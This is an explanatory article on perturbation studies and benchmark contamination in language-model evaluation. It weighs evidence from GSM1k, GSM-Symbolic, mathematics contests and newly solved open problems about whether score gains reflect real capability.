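# Perturbation studies and failure counterexamples as evidence against AI benchmark trends

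## What is a perturbation study, and what is it used to argue against?

A perturbation study changes the items of a test in a controlled way and compares scores before and after. Researchers have run many such studies on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce text. They take problems that a system already solves, change a name, add a sentence or enlarge a puzzle, and check whether the system still succeeds. A task that the system gets wrong can then be used as a failure counterexample, meaning evidence against a general claim about the system's ability.

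Critics usually use perturbation studies to dispute the common view that the steep rise in scores on standard tests shows that AI has become more capable. How far they succeed depends on what the researchers changed and on which of several quite different conclusions the critics want to draw.

### Models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers feed it an enormous quantity of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting what comes next. It builds an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long working before it answers. Developers usually do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out to be right and so works best where a computer can check the answer. According to *AI is advancing far faster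 than our annual report can track*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, all major general-purpose models now receive reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Much of the perturbation literature starts from one called GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as OpenAI's collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, sixteen people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to spoil the problem.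 *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the split as 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. A model's score is the share of test problems for which its final number is correct, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

In 2021 this test was hard for machines. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, in what they called a naive extrapolation from their own results, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they had tried. By June 2024 the best reported scores were above 95%, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Many such rises together make an aggregate trend, which is the change over time in an average or index of performance across many tasks.

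### Contamination

GSM8K is public, so a high score on it may reflect contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. With an AI system, evaluators often cannot inspect the training data to tell which of these happened.

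Developers try to filter test questions out of the training data, typically by deleting text that shares long strings of words or characters with a benchmark, but this misses rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

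Even when no questions leak, a new question may be so similar in structure to thousands in the training data that a model can follow the familiar pattern without the reasoning the question was meant to require. Angulo and colleagues also count this as contamination, and they point out that keeping the test secret does not prevent it. Altering the questions might at least expose it, which is a large part of the appeal of perturbation studies.

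Perturbation studies predate today's models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of Wikipedia paragraphs and tested sixteen systems on questions about them. To a paragraph about the Super Bowl, for instance, they added a line about a Jeff Dean who played in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had correctly answered John Elway now answered Jeff Dean. Average scores fell from 75 to 36 out of 100 when they chose the most damaging sentence for each system. When they chose the sentence at random, the systems still lost about 29 points, while people lost 3.4. Training one system on such sentences largely fixed the problem, but most of the improvement vanished when Jia and Liang moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the false answers.

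### The kinds of alteration

An invented problem in the style of GSM8K shows what researchers can change. Nadia fills 6 boxes with 8 candles each, keeps 10 candles and sells the rest at $3 each. How much money does she take in? The answer is $114, because she has 48 candles and sells 38 of them.

| Alteration | The problem afterwards | Right answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question of the same type | A school buys 4 crates of 15 oranges, throws away 9 and shares the rest equally among 17 children. How many does each child get? | 3 | The same, if the writers match it with care |
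| New names or numbers | Tomas fills 7 boxes with 9 candles each, keeps 12 and sells the rest at $4 each. | $204 | The same, if the numbers stay about as large |
| Distractor | As before, but five of the candles that Nadia sells are slightly shorter than the others. | $114 | The same arithmetic, plus a judgement of relevance |
| Usual method made wrong | Nadia sells the first candle at $3 and each later one at $1 more than the one before. | $817 | Harder |
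| Question turned round | Nadia takes in $114. What is the price of a candle? | $3 | Similar, perhaps a little harder |
| Larger problem | Twenty sellers each have their own boxes, kept candles and price. What do they take in altogether? | Depends on the figures | Harder, through length alone |
| Impossible premise | Nadia keeps 60 of her 48 candles. | None | A different task |

A distractor is added text that looks relevant but does not change the answer. Another well-known alteration, the reversed fact, tests memory by asking a model that learned "A is B" in training which thing is B. It does not properly apply to word problems, because they supply their own facts and reversing the question tests arithmetic instead.

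The last column matters most because the inference depends on it. If the altered questions are exactly as hard as the originals, the obvious explanation for a lower score is that the originals, or very similar questions, were in the training data. If the altered questions are harder, we would expect any test-taker to score lower on them. Scores also vary by chance. On 100 questions, a model that gets 90% right in the long run will often score three points above or below that, so a small drop on a small test means very little.

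It takes work to make new problems as hard as the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues commissioned new problems in the style of GSM8K, they asked the writers to match the number of steps. They then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched, because models do worse with larger numbers even when the reasoning is the same. They also gave fourteen people fifteen minutes on each set, and these people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

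*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar check on a broader set of alterations. It altered each of the 1,319 test problems in eight ways, including new numbers, numbers with more digits, an extra operation, a reversed question, a rewording, a distractor and a missing fact. People scored 96.77% on the originals and 98.75% on the altered versions, while OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 93.25% to 85.58%. The human scores are decent evidence that the alterations did not make the problems harder for people overall. They are weaker evidence about any single kind of alteration, because the 98.75% figure pools all eight and because educated adults do grade-school arithmetic so well that a modest increase in difficulty would barely change their scores.

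Some perturbations change a problem so that its usual method no longer works, and nobody claims that the altered problem is equally difficult. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each of 279 competition problems. Both were edited equally lightly, but the original method solves only the first. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the first version and 78% on the second. Huang and colleagues say that the second set is more difficult, so the drop does not prove that the model had memorized anything. The wrong answers are better evidence of memorization. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random and asks for the chance that they sit side by side. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 of them are consecutive, which gives 1/12. The altered problem picks the three in order and requires the first to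 sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered picks, and each of the 10 consecutive groups qualifies in two directions, which gives 20/720, or 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of twenty trials, and in 30% of its failures it reduced the new condition to the old one and followed the original reasoning to 1/12. An arithmetic slip would not reliably produce the answer to the original problem. After reading twenty errors per model, Huang and colleagues attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, though these figures are rough because the sample is so small.

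When a study enlarges a problem, as researchers at Apple did with puzzles in 2025, a fall in accuracy is not by itself a sign that the model no longer understands the method. Suppose that a model carries out each arithmetic step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never catches a mistake. It then gets a problem of n steps right with probability p^n. If p is 0.99, it solves the three-step candle problem 97% of the time, but it solves the version with twenty sellers, which takes 79 steps, only 45% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real models' errors are not so independent and reasoning models can recheck their work.

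An impossible premise changes the correct response from solving the problem to objecting to it. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) found that the two stronger of four models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, held up well under rewording and irrelevant context. Yet they flagged an impossible premise only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. This is a real defect, but a model could fail to check premises and still do arithmetic perfectly.

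### Three conclusions

Critics have drawn at least three conclusions from drops in a model's score on altered questions, often without distinguishing between them.

The most modest claim is that the reported score is inflated. Showing this requires a fresh test set, with questions the model cannot have seen because they were written or released after its training or kept private. The overfitting gap is the score on the old public test minus the score on a fresh test of equal difficulty. Failures on harder questions, however striking, don't establish inflation, because the added difficulty could also lower the score.

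An inflated score does not establish the much stronger claim that the model does not reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored six points lower on the new problems from Zhang and colleagues, but it still solved more than half of them, and it cannot have memorized any. They concluded that overfit models do reason, but less well than their scores suggest. The absence of a gap does not prove that a model reasons either, since a shortcut that works on every question of a familiar type will also work on new ones. To show that a model does not reason, researchers have to define reasoning, find alterations that a reasoner would handle easily, rule out length and difficulty as explanations, and account for the problems that the model still gets right. In their abstract, Mirzadeh and colleagues go from falling scores to the hypothesis that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning".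 This is a legitimate hypothesis, but the scores alone do not establish it.

The third conclusion, that the upward trend is unreal, concerns change over time. Let R be the reported score, F the score on fresh questions and G the gap between them, so that R = F + G. Between two dates, the reported score rises by (F2 − F1) + (G2 − G1), so a constant gap cancels out. If a benchmark score climbs from 40% to 90% with a gap of eight points at both dates, the score on fresh questions climbs from 32% to 82%, and the whole fifty-point rise is genuine in this sense. For none of the rise to be genuine, the gap would have to grow by fifty points. A study of one generation of models measures G only once, so even if it finds a large gap, it cannot show whether the gap grew. The same reasoning applies to trends in other units, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human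 time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a finding that contamination has increased over the years. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesize that rising scores on reasoning benchmarks partly reflect rising contamination by reworded duplicates. In their experiments, adding such duplicates at a realistic rate, about 4 training items in 10,000, raised scores on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, by 10 to 11 points. The gain appeared on questions that had no duplicate in the added data, so scores on fresh questions of the same type would rise too, and the overfitting gap would not capture the gain. Detecting it would also require testing on related benchmarks. The gains mostly did not appear there, although the comparison test for MuSR was a poor one, on which Olmo 3 scored near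 chance. The search for duplicates covered only one model's training data, and the growth over time is inferred from training collections having become thousands of times larger since 2020. Confirming that growth would require repeating the search on the data behind earlier and later models and showing that the inflation rose along with the scores.

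## Do scores fall on new questions that models cannot have seen?

When researchers gave language models new grade-school problems in 2024, some models scored up to eight points lower than on the old ones, while the strongest models of the time scored almost the same on both. Later evidence comes from mathematics contests and, in 2026, from problems that nobody had solved.

### Measuring the gap

An overfitting gap, the difference between a model's scores on an old public test and a fresh one, measures overfitting only if the two tests are equally hard. Suppose a model has seen none of the questions on either test and solves 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If four in five old questions are easy but only three in five new ones are, the model scores 90% on the old test and 85% on the new one. Someone who assumed the tests were equally hard would attribute this five-point gap to overfitting,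 but it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

Chance can also produce a gap between scores on the old and new tests. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 1,205, this is 0.86 points, so the model will score between 88.3% and 91.7% about 95% of the time. The gap includes the error in both scores. If the old test has 1,319 questions, as GSM8K does, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, and the gap has to exceed roughly 2.3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For a model that scores near 50%, the threshold is about 3.9 points.

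### New grade-school problems

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 new problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned at the data company Scale AI to imitate GSM8K. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems, asked for an original one of similar difficulty and forbade chatbots. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those where the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced the set to 1,375, and matching the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K reduced it to 1,205. The work cost about $180,000 in wages.

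Besides the timed test, in which people did slightly better on the new problems, Zhang and colleagues ran two more checks of whether the new problems matched the old ones. In the first, they showed nineteen people sets of four old problems and one new one, and rewarded them for spotting the new one. The participants picked it 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and a difference that small over 1,205 attempts could easily be luck. In the second, two models whose training data predated GSM8K each scored about the same on both sets. This check is weak because the largest version of one of the models, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set, and scores that low cannot show which set is harder.

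Zhang and colleagues then ran 63 models on both sets. The table shows some of their results, as percentages, from the final version of the paper (earlier versions give different figures). The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the gap that chance alone would rarely exceed.

| Model | GSM8K (old) | GSM1k (new) | Gap | Chance margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
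| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | 2.2 |
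| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | 3.0 |

Seventeen of the 63 models scored lower on the new problems by more than the chance margin, where luck alone would produce one or two such drops. Two models scored higher by more than that margin. The overfitting was concentrated in certain families. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did better on the old problems at almost every size, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern less strongly. Several of the models that overfitted most were little known but ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their developers had mostly been trying to raise their GSM8K scores.

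The most capable models available at the time showed no gap beyond what chance could explain. The new problems may have been slightly easier, which could hide a true gap of about one point but is very unlikely to hide one of eight points.

A model may have seen the old questions and still show only a small gap. Memorizing a question raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong, so GPT-4o, which solved 92.9% of the new problems, could have gained at most about seven points by memorizing the entire old test. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier models' results: their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough that exposure no longer matters much. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large had no gap while Mistral's smaller models did, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the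 data only for its largest model.

To find out whether memorization caused the gaps, they calculated how probable each model made the text of the GSM8K test questions. Their measure is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given all the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text that was in their training data. Across the models, this measure and the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.36 (the paper's abstract prints the same number as r², but the analysis makes clear that it is the correlation itself). That is a modest relationship. Squared, it comes to 0.13, so differences in this measure account for only about an eighth of the variation in the models' ranking by gap.

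Memorization doesn't explain some models' results. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but a fairly low probability of producing the GSM8K questions. The Llemma models had a high probability of producing them, and their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in the training data, yet these models showed hardly any gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. A developer can also overfit a benchmark by training on similar material, or by producing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best on it.

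Accuracy on the new problems ranged from under 1% for GPT-2 to 93% for GPT-4o, so a gap of at most eight points between old and new problems cannot account for much of the general rise in scores. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, so later models may have seen it.

### A precedent from image recognition

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had already asked this question about programs that name the object in a photograph. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks on which such programs had competed for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources, restricted the ImageNet photographs to a similar period and gave the labellers the original instructions. Every program scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points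 on ImageNet.

These drops are larger than almost anything in GSM1k. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because developers had spent years adjusting their programs and keeping whatever raised the score on the same test images. Recht and colleagues separate the drop into the effect of this adjustment, a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance explains about one percentage point. Separating the other two parts requires scores from many programs. If years of adjustment had inflated the old scores, the latest programs should have lost the most, because developers had adjusted them for the longest.

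In fact the latest programs lost slightly less. AlexNet, the program that began the field's rapid progress, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, and PNASNet, the best in the comparison, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The distance between them was therefore 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the programs, a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

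The slope is greater than 1, so each point of progress on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the programs barely changed. Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the images they had collected, so the new test was apparently harder than the old one despite their care in building it.

This is a good reason to distrust any reported gap that comes without a check on difficulty. It is also a clear case of a field making real progress even though its scores were too high. It is less useful as evidence about language models. Developers of image programs used the test to choose between designs but did not train the programs on the test images. A language model may have been trained on the questions and their answers, which could inflate its score far more.

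### Contests as fresh tests

Commissioning new problems is expensive, and models may have seen them soon after publication. Mathematics contests provide hard new problems every year, and their organisers already check that the problems are original. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on contests shortly after they take place. They prefer this to altering old problems, as *GSM-Symbolic* did, because an altered problem can usually be solved with the same reasoning as the original.

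In one comparison, Balunovic and colleagues used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US olympiad with thirty numerical-answer questions a year. By 2025 the 2024 questions had been online for a year. To allow for differences in difficulty, they found the rank that a model's 2025 score would have earned among that year's human contestants, then looked up the score that earned the same rank in 2024. The model should get roughly that score on the 2024 questions. Many models scored higher than expected on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points, and the Chinese model QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. The discrepancy between the two years was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

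On a test of thirty questions, chance in which questions appear can move the score of a model with a long-run accuracy of 90% by about 11 points either way. Running a model four times on each question, as MathArena did, does not remove this source of error. Testing many models does not remove it either, because they all face the same thirty questions, and an easy set may raise all their scores. Adjusting for human results helps only to the extent that models and people find the same questions hard. A ten-point discrepancy on AIME is therefore weak evidence of contamination on its own. The contrast with HMMT makes it more convincing, and a forty-point discrepancy is far too large to be due to chance.

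New contests can also include problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found that eight of the thirty AIME 2025 problems, and one HMMT problem, already existed online in a similar form. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

Still, models improved greatly on the newer questions. On HMMT 2025, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%. Scores rose sharply with the first reasoning models, some of which came out before the contest and so cannot have trained on its questions. GPT-5 later reached 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the contest, so contamination may have inflated its score, but contamination can hardly explain a rise that began with models released before the contest.

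These contests check only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by guessing a pattern. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) therefore tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs for six problems. They began testing within hours of the problems' release and ran each model four times on every problem. Two experienced olympiad contestants graded each proof out of 7, so the maximum total score was 42.

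Seven of the eleven models in the final version of the study averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Of the models available before the problems were released, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than a trivial amount, averaging 10.3 points, or about 25%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 scored highest overall, with 12.6 points, or 30%. The models almost always presented failed proofs as correct, whereas people usually know when they have not solved a problem.

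Petrov and colleagues trace some of the errors to training that rewards a single final answer. One problem asked for every positive integer k that makes a certain expression a whole number in all cases. QwQ correctly found that every even number works, but then got the form of the answer wrong and gave only 2. Other models checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue, which is a sensible tactic in a contest like AIME but doesn't prove the result.

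Petrov and colleagues showed that a model could be excellent at producing numerical answers and nearly incapable of writing a rigorous proof, which a reader of the AIME scores would not have guessed. The difference between high AIME scores and low USAMO scores is not an overfitting gap, however, because USAMO problems are harder and require proofs instead of numerical answers. To measure an overfitting gap, Petrov and colleagues would have had to grade proofs for older USAMO problems as well.

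In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, which earned a gold medal on new problems that required proofs (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). These systems were not yet public, and the models that were public did much worse. When the MathArena team ran six of them on the same problems, GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. Even this result depended on letting each model write 32 proofs and choose the best, and one grader estimated that scores would otherwise have fallen below 10%. How well AI could write olympiad proofs in 2025 therefore depended heavily on the system and on how much computation it could use.

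At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) earned the first perfect score by an AI, and a system from Huawei matched it. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and that the rules barred any human help. RedNote's solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored the full 42 points.

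The IMO changes its problems every year, so the difference between scores of 35 and 42 points is a poor measure of the exact rate of improvement. But leaked questions cannot explain either score. The new problems may still have resembled old ones closely enough for a model to reuse their solutions. This is hard to rule out because people write contest problems to be solvable in a few hours with known methods.

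### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is a stricter test because there is no answer to leak. Until recently, such problems were useless for testing AI, since every model would have scored zero. But within a few months of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) considers this unprecedented in the history of science. The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November 2026, working with internal Claude models.

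Many of the other results came from OpenAI, which released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined these papers in *On mass-produced math*. The papers fully solve about 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Computer checking is useful here because open problems have no answer key and grading by hand is slow and fallible. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others, an error rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

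Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which are exceptions that disprove a conjecture. A model might find one by searching through a vast number of cases, without much theory, but that would not explain most of the results.

Contamination can still happen in two ways. First, a problem may be listed as open although somebody has already solved it. This happened with the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected on a website by Thomas Bloom. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the solutions were years old. Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* recounts that when people began posting AI solutions to Erdős problems in late 2025, readers soon found the first few in earlier work. New proofs followed in January 2026. The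 old solutions had gone unnoticed because few people were working on these problems, so a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be much less likely to be overlooked.

Models can also draw on published methods. Roman Sauer, a mathematician whose response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems. The models had evidently learned the technique from the literature. Sauer was still impressed, because the two problems were almost unrelated, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Using published methods on a new problem shouldn't count as contamination, since every mathematician does it. A critic could fairly say that the models recombine existing ideas, but that is different from repeating answers they have seen.

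The solved problems therefore refute the broad claim that AI succeeds in mathematics only by recalling solutions from its training data. We can't use them to measure a model's overfitting gap on any benchmark, because there is no old score to subtract a new one from. A company could train one model that proves new theorems and another whose GSM8K score is eight points too high. We also can't use them to judge how reliable a model is on ordinary questions, because people hear mainly about the successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results of this kind "an existence proof", meaning that they show AI can make important contributions to mathematics but not how often it does.

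A success rate requires a list of problems fixed in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built such a benchmark from problems that professional mathematicians tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's release also allows a rough calculation, because Leech and colleagues report that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model got results on roughly 9% of them. No mathematician had solved any of these problems, so the model's failure on the other 91% is poor evidence that it cannot reason.

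## Do models fail when names, numbers or an irrelevant sentence are changed?

When researchers at Apple changed the names and numbers in grade-school math problems in 2024, most language models scored a few points lower, and the strongest scored about the same. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered scores far more, even for the best models of the time. Chance and harder arithmetic may explain much of the first drop. The second drop is too large to be chance, so the dispute is over whether the added sentences were really irrelevant.

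### Filling in templates

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. In one of the original problems, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings her total to 62 toys. The solver must find how many balls were in the tube (14). Each blank has a range of permitted values, and conditions keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 questions each. This costs much less than commissioning new problems like those in GSM1k, but the resulting questions keep the original stories and solution steps.

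The study covered 25 models. Most were small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. In the main experiments, every prompt began with the same eight solved problems, which showed the model how to write out its working.

The table gives some of their results as percentages. The first column gives the score on the 100 original problems, and the other columns give average scores over many altered versions.

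| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Also one more clause | Also two more clauses | Also an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
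| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, Gemma2-9b's score fell by eight points and GPT-4o's by a tenth of a point. Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower than on the original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also thought it important that a model's score varied across the 50 tests, with more than 12 points between Gemma2-9b's best and worst, because they argued that such changes would not so easily affect a student who understood the problems.

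Changing only the names left scores close to those on the original problems, so most of the drop came from changing the numbers. This pattern fits two explanations equally well. A model may have memorized answers, in which case a stored answer of 14 would still be right when the owner of the toys had a different name, but wrong when the numbers changed. Or it may have memorized nothing and simply make more mistakes with awkward numbers.

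### Could the drop be luck?

A score on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points for a model that gets half of them right and about 2 points for one that gets 95% right. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) objected that this error could explain most of the drops. They published a revised version of their post, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, in ICLR Blogposts in 2025.

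Chance could just about explain Gemma2-9b's drop of eight points. If its true accuracy is 79.1% on the original problems too, the standard error on a 100-question test is 4.1 points, and the model will score between about 71 and 87 on 95% of such tests. It scored 87 on the originals, at the very edge of that range. Chance also explains most of the variation between the 50 tests, since scores that each carry an error of several points are bound to differ.

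Ivanova and colleagues ran this kind of test on all 25 models. Three did significantly worse with new names and numbers (Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and a version of Mistral-7b), one did significantly better (Llama3-8b), and 21 showed no significant difference.

Two of even those four results are doubtful, because Apple's table seems to contain a copying error. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests, scored 50 and 33 on the original problems. The table lists both at 25.6 with new names and numbers, and their scores also match in three other columns. The two versions of Llama3-8b scored 61 and 74 on the originals, but the table lists both at 74.6 on the altered set. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the models for *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma-7b scored 48.0 on the originals and 47.7 on the altered problems,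 so the 24-point drop in Apple's table disappeared. Llama3-8b lost nearly 8 points, whereas Apple's table showed a gain of almost 14.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had done their own significance test, checking whether the 50 scores on the altered tests could have an average equal to the score on the originals. For Gemma2-9b, the 50 scores average 79.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error of that average is only 0.42 points, so the original score of 87 is almost nineteen standard errors away. On the critics' calculation, it is 1.9 standard errors away. The results differ, on the same data, because Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 87 as exact, whereas the critics treat it as one noisy measurement.

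In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their approach with a picture of an ideal reasoner. Let o be an original problem and x the same problem with only the names changed. Someone who truly understands the problem will, they say, behave as follows:

P(x right | o right) = 1 and P(x right | o wrong) = 0.

An ideal reasoner's score would not vary when the names change, so there would be no chance error to allow for. The researchers compared it to a pupil who can do all the grade-school questions on a test and none of the high-school ones. It would be misleading to say this pupil has a 50% chance on each question. Gemma2-9b did not behave like the ideal reasoner, because it failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved. The researchers also conceded that their results are "statistically non-significant" under their critics' assumptions, and left readers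 to decide whether to accept those assumptions.

The analogy with the pupil is partly fair. Some problems are easy for a given model whatever the names and numbers, so a calculation that gives every question the same probability overstates the role of luck. But the ideal reasoner never makes mistakes, so a model that understood every problem and slipped once in fifty would fail the standard, as would most people. Apple's researchers grant that people slip too, but think this is extremely rare. The people who checked GSM-Plus got about 3% of the original problems wrong. Failing the standard shows that a model is unreliable to some degree, but doesn't show that it cannot reason. The argument also covers only changed names, which lowered average scores little.

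A more useful test treats the original problems as a fifty-first set of names and numbers. If nothing is special about them, their score should be similar to the other fifty. For Gemma2-9b, the other fifty scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the original score of 87 is 2.6 standard deviations above their average, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred times. The spread is smaller than the critics' 4.1 points because each test draws on the same 100 templates. Gemma2-9b's drop is therefore probably real, though much less certain than Apple's test made it seem, while GPT-4o's drop is clearly consistent with chance.

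Długosz and colleagues made this kind of comparison properly with a mixed model, a statistical method for data that come in groups. They fitted, for each language model,

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bV + uₜ,

where p is the chance of a right answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, and uₜ allows each template t to have its own difficulty. If b is below zero, the altered problems are harder for that model. To find out how far b could be due to the choice of problems, they drew new samples of templates 2,000 times and fitted the equation again each time.

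Of the 20 open-weight models tested, 8 scored significantly worse and none scored significantly better. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if there were no real changes. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's fall from 60.0 to 39.7 remained significant.

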